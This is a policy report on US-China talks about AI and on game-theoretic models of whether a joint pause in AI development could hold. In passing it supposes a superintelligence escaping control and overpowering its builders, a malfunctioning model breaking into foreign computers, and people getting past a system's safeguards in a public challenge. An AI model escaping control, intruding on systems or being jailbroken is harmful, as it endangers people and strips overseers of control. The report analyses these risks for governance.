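American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

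Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Washington later that month. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel to communicate about incidents. China announced the same things but called the subject AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the name "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

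| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | How anyone would check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | What the talks should achieve |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", according to Trump | What the guardrails are |

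Bessent says the channel will let either side promptly warn the other about a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Chinese officials mistaking a malfunctioning American model's break-in to Chinese computers for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen next.

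The November round was meant to settle such details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone on the Chinese negotiating side as saying that officials had run out of time for specifics in September. The commentary suggested that they next define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what to do about a government that fails to report them. Bessent's expected agenda instead included checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's public summary.

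It is unclear whether the round took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, described it only as due that month. Neither government appears to have published a result since.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither point appears in the Chinese account, although both fit Xi's general call for human control. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

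### How far is this from a control agreement?

Neither government has promised to give up a model, a chip or a training run. The closest thing to a limit is the understanding about military operations, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition". The understanding is shallow by the measure Downs and his co-authors use, because few generals want to let a machine start a war on its own. It is also easier to accept than limits on autonomous weapons, which armies already use once a war has begun.

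The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, which did not reduce either superpower's arsenal. The test ban followed within weeks, but it had been under negotiation for years. The two governments have not begun to negotiate what a limit on AI would cover or how they would verify it.

Many specialists think the United States and China should start with limited talks on AI rather than a broad agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides regularly exchange information instead of seeking a bargain, and consider red lines only after they have built some trust. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow subjects on which the risks are clearly shared. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose modeling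 the talks on those the two countries' armed forces hold about safety at sea. In their view, such talks can last if the meetings are regular and the scope is narrow.

China also wants a wider forum. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Using the UN would give a say to countries without leading AI companies. But Trump rejects global regulation, and a larger group would probably take longer to agree.

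Modest talks could still make a control agreement more likely by changing what governments believe. Yuyuan Tantian argues that nobody can learn how the risks develop without a record of cases, which can't be built without incident reports. If both governments trusted such a record, they would have evidence closer to the strontium measurements of the 1950s. They would first have to agree on what to report, and each would have to admit its own companies' failures to its main competitor.

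Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that the issues left for that meeting include tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.

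## Could a pause in AI development between rival states hold?

No two governments have paused AI development together, so the evidence on whether a pause could last comes from game theory and simulations. In all of these models, a pause could hold in some circumstances. They differ on whether a government would want to break a pause that its rival was keeping, and therefore on how much verification a pause would need.

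### From a race to the bottom to an assurance game

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity towards the other teams if one of them wins safely.

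A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but its victory is more likely to end in disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*n* × enmity), where *n* is the number of teams, or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ at 1 and enmity at its maximum of 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If the enmity between two teams is half as great, they take no risks.

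In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Inspections could have a similar effect if a pause broke down, since inspectors would have learned who was ahead.

These teams decide how carefully to race, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether states should want to race at all. People who want the United States to race usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. A rival that saw the United States getting close would then have reason to attack American data centres. A superintelligence that escaped control could overpower the state that built it, and if it stayed under control,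 the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer joint restraint to racing alone, which makes the race an assurance game.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, holding back together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, and even patchy inspections might make it that confident. But these numbers are only an illustration, and Katzke and Futerman also show how fear could lead a state to race. If American leaders saw a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China would build one if they didn't, they would build it if they considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

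*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, finds much the same threshold as the two-state model. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to make racing alone not worthwhile. One reader replied that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, and that the prospect of a vastly longer life through superintelligence might tempt individual leaders even if their countries had little to gain.

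Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are more cautious in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models two countries choosing between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. If the risks of speed outweigh the advantage of being first, cooperation becomes more stable, but both countries may still choose the faster pace. The basic model assumes that one of the two will certainly build AI able to replace people at most economic and military tasks, so it excludes a lasting pause.

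### When would a state choose to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control over AI would have to be for each of two states to pause development. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on what goes into the model, which has four variables.

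| Variable | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | The front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth |
| Winner's advantage (*W*) | How much the loser misses out on, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| Cost of lost control (*C*) | How bad a catastrophe would be for each state, compared with a safe win worth 1 |
| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How far the outcome depends on luck instead of on the lead |

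Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses takes no risk, while a state that races moves faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The 15% figure is therefore a judgement that falls between these answers rather than a survey result.

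If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Let *R* be the chance that a state's rival would win in that case. The appendix derives four thresholds, two for each state, which reduce to two rules. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *R* − 1

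If its rival races, it should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *R* − 1

Both thresholds rise with *R*, because a state that is likely to lose has more to gain from the extra speed. For two equal rivals, *R* is 0.5. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. The two states therefore race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The table shows how a lead changes this.

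| Front-runner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Assurance game | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A state with a large lead is the first to pause, since it would probably win anyway and has little reason to add risk. Its rival may then race because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause in AI would leave the leader ahead, at least at first, whereas the Baruch Plan would eventually have ended the American lead.

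A pause is easier to hold when luck plays a larger part in who wins the race. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing brings a less reliable advantage. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where players did not know where the danger began, which weakened the case for holding back. A smaller prize also helps. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the original thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

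The assumed 15% risk has a less obvious effect, because in the model going faster means accepting more risk. If racing carried a 30% risk, equal rivals would agree to pause once *C* passed 0.6, but neither would pause alone until it passed 21. At a 5% risk, those thresholds would be 2.9 and 5.2. A riskier race therefore makes pausing together more attractive and pausing alone harder, so there are more cases in which a pause depends on the two sides trusting each other.

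The formulas also make a pause look better than it might be. In them, when both states pause, one still ends up with superintelligence, and without any risk. But a pause could end before anyone has solved the problem of control, and the two governments would then face the same choice again.

A government that expected extinction would presumably put *C* far above 8.9, and would then pause alone. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has paused alone, which suggests that they doubt either the 15% or the scale of the disaster. Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a pause now, but argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They point to the open letters of 2023, the Bletchley Park declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But the latest government decisions they describe date from May 2024,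 and one of their examples is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Why the time to respond runs out

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in which the United States and China would pause AI development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long such a pause could last. Gan assumes that each state would most like to break the pause in secret while the other kept it. That makes the pause a prisoner's dilemma, so it needs monitoring as well as trust.

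In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader alone paused, the follower would have less to learn from it as the gap narrowed, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six.

If both states pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But both keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has four times the computing power it had at the start, so it catches up with the leader's paused models sooner than if it had cheated from the start. This gives the leader less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

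Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and its victim gets 0.6. If the victim finds out in time, it restarts development and both get 1. Compared with an open race, keeping the pause is worth 1.5 more and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more. On average, a country gains nothing by cheating if its chance of getting away with it is 68% (1.5/2.2) or less, so inspectors have to catch at least 32% of attempts in time.

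With monitoring of intensity *m*, inspectors catch a cheat within *w* months with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*), so halving the time available doubles the intensity needed for the same chance of detection. In the example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. In general, a pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating reduces neither country's payoff by more than it gains from cooperating.

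| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. Other assumptions move that date a long way.

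| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |

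Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose if the pause collapses and is willing to pay more for monitoring. When monitoring costs half as much, the pause is limited by its planned length, which Gan sets at 36 months. A country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

The last row matters for the United States and China. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too quick for the monitoring in the example. American restrictions on chip sales keep China's computing power lower, so they could lengthen the time China would need to catch up, even though they make the two governments trust each other less. An agreement to build fewer chips would also lengthen the catch-up time, and it would apply to both sides.

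### How much weight can the numbers bear?

Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the values. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, because a secret project with more chips will be faster unless something else limits it.

The standard for a successful pause is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats still has a 68% chance of success, and only the expected payoff deters it. A government that feared ruin might want to cut that chance to 10%. At the start of the pause, this would take six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5.

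Gan may, however, exaggerate the reward for cheating. In the model, a country loses once its rival overtakes it during the pause. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first, about four months after restarting.

Gan counts the money and effort that inspections require but leaves out the secrets they might expose, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. The omission is serious because monitoring has to become more intensive as the pause goes on. If losing secrets were as great a burden to a country as the inspections, the total burden would double, and the pause in Gan's example could not start.

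Katzke and Futerman think such inspections would expose relatively little, because a project to build superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, and a government could keep these apart from the computers that run its military AI. They accept that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler test. They value a lasting agreement at 1, and both a catastrophe and a lost race at 0. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the cheat's chance of winning, is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, inspectors only have to keep the cheat's chance of winning below 74%. If winning is worth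 2, the limit falls to 56%, which is only slightly better than even odds. Aarne and Petrie admit that a government would probably rather lose to another country than to AI, which makes cheating more tempting than it is in their formula.

Chips could be made with a built-in processor that either reports forbidden training or blocks it. A state that found a way around blocking could gain a longer lead than one that evaded reporting, because its rival's chips would still block the training.

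Both the length and the benefit of a pause are uncertain. In Gan's simulation, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a 24-month pause by both countries lowers this to 7%. These figures apply only if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can end the danger from the other's programme. If the other programme continues until it also reaches the most advanced AI, the chance of catastrophe is 79% with the pause and 99% without it. A pause may therefore achieve little unless the countries also agree on what happens afterwards.

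Gan's most surprising result is that a pause can be harder to sustain when governments think a race is more dangerous. In the main example, governments see a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race. If they believed the simulation's figure of 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better not to restart, because joining the race would probably be fatal. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less deadly and the threat more believable, but the pause could hold only from about month 6 to month 10. If governments put the chance of catastrophe at 28%, the threat would be believable from the start, but a pause would be worth so little that it would fail almost at once.

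A greater shared danger can make a pause more valuable but also harder to enforce. The difficulty of enforcement matters only if a government would want to break the pause while its rival kept to it. Katzke and Futerman think a government that understood the danger would not want to. Their argument is weaker for a government that believes it can control the AI it builds.

The models also assume that both states are ready to race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke it to start. (Dung also co-wrote the paper by Roussel and colleagues.) Some Chinese companies do have such ambitions. In late 2025 Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.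 But a company's plan does not show that the Chinese government is racing. If the government is not, it would lose less from a pause than the models suggest.

Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, whereas in Gan's model both know the size of the gap. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to overtake it might abandon a pause even though the rival was keeping to it.

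### States outside the pause

None of the pause models includes a third country. Roussel and colleagues expect that a pause would make sense in fewer situations if there were more players. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually increase the danger. In the many-actor formula, the risk falls only a little if a few members hold back while many others carry on.

A country outside the agreement would keep catching up with the paused leaders, as a cheating member would, but openly and without breaking any promise. It could also learn from what the leaders had already published. Once it caught up, the members would have to bring it into the agreement, stop it or resume their own work.

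*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China and the NATO countries agree to cap the computing power used in training, while a few weaker states stay out. In its scenario, one of these states obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so the paper recommends letting members leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, so that they could stay ahead of the newcomer. If no outsider could catch up, the paper would not give members a right to leave.

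The members could reduce this danger by keeping advanced chips away from outsiders, just as the superpowers restricted exports of nuclear equipment. A pause would give the United States and China a shared reason to do so, since a newcomer would threaten both. But a Chinese chip industry outside the agreement could supply the newcomer.

### How should a pause end?

Most people who propose a pause want AI's benefits eventually, so an agreement has to specify when development may resume. Past treaties offer little guidance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reviews eight cases, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ozone agreements, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The agreements mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

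The paper compares several conditions for raising the limit on training. The table shows how well each would track the real danger, how easily governments could tell when they had met it, and how much freedom it would leave them.

| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays unless all agree to lift it | Medium | High | Low |
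| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Ending a pause on a fixed date is simple, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the pause preparing to resume. Ending it after a period without incidents has other problems. Such a period would show only that today's limited systems were safe, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. Ending it when states form a joint project would remove the reason to race, but this would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and any state whose participation was essential could prolong the pause by refusing to join.

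Progress in safety is closest to what matters, but researchers don't agree on what would count as enough. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide, or require AI systems to pass a test, such as withstanding people's attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers. Current systems would struggle with a strict version of this test. In one public challenge, several people broke through a system's safeguards in all ten test cases within five days.

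The paper therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or let it end.

Five years is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example. If computing power doubled every six months, each country would finish the pause with about a thousand times as much as it had at the start. Aarne and Petrie warn that a sudden collapse of the pause could release all of this computing power at once and start a faster race than the one the pause had stopped. Raising the limit in small steps, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes, would reduce that danger. Gan also suggests requiring inspectors to detect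 cheating faster as the pause goes on.

It also matters what happens if governments disagree. Under the five-year proposal, a government that wanted to resume could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the pause would end. If the pause instead lasted until every government agreed to lift it, a single government could prolong it indefinitely, so others might refuse to sign.
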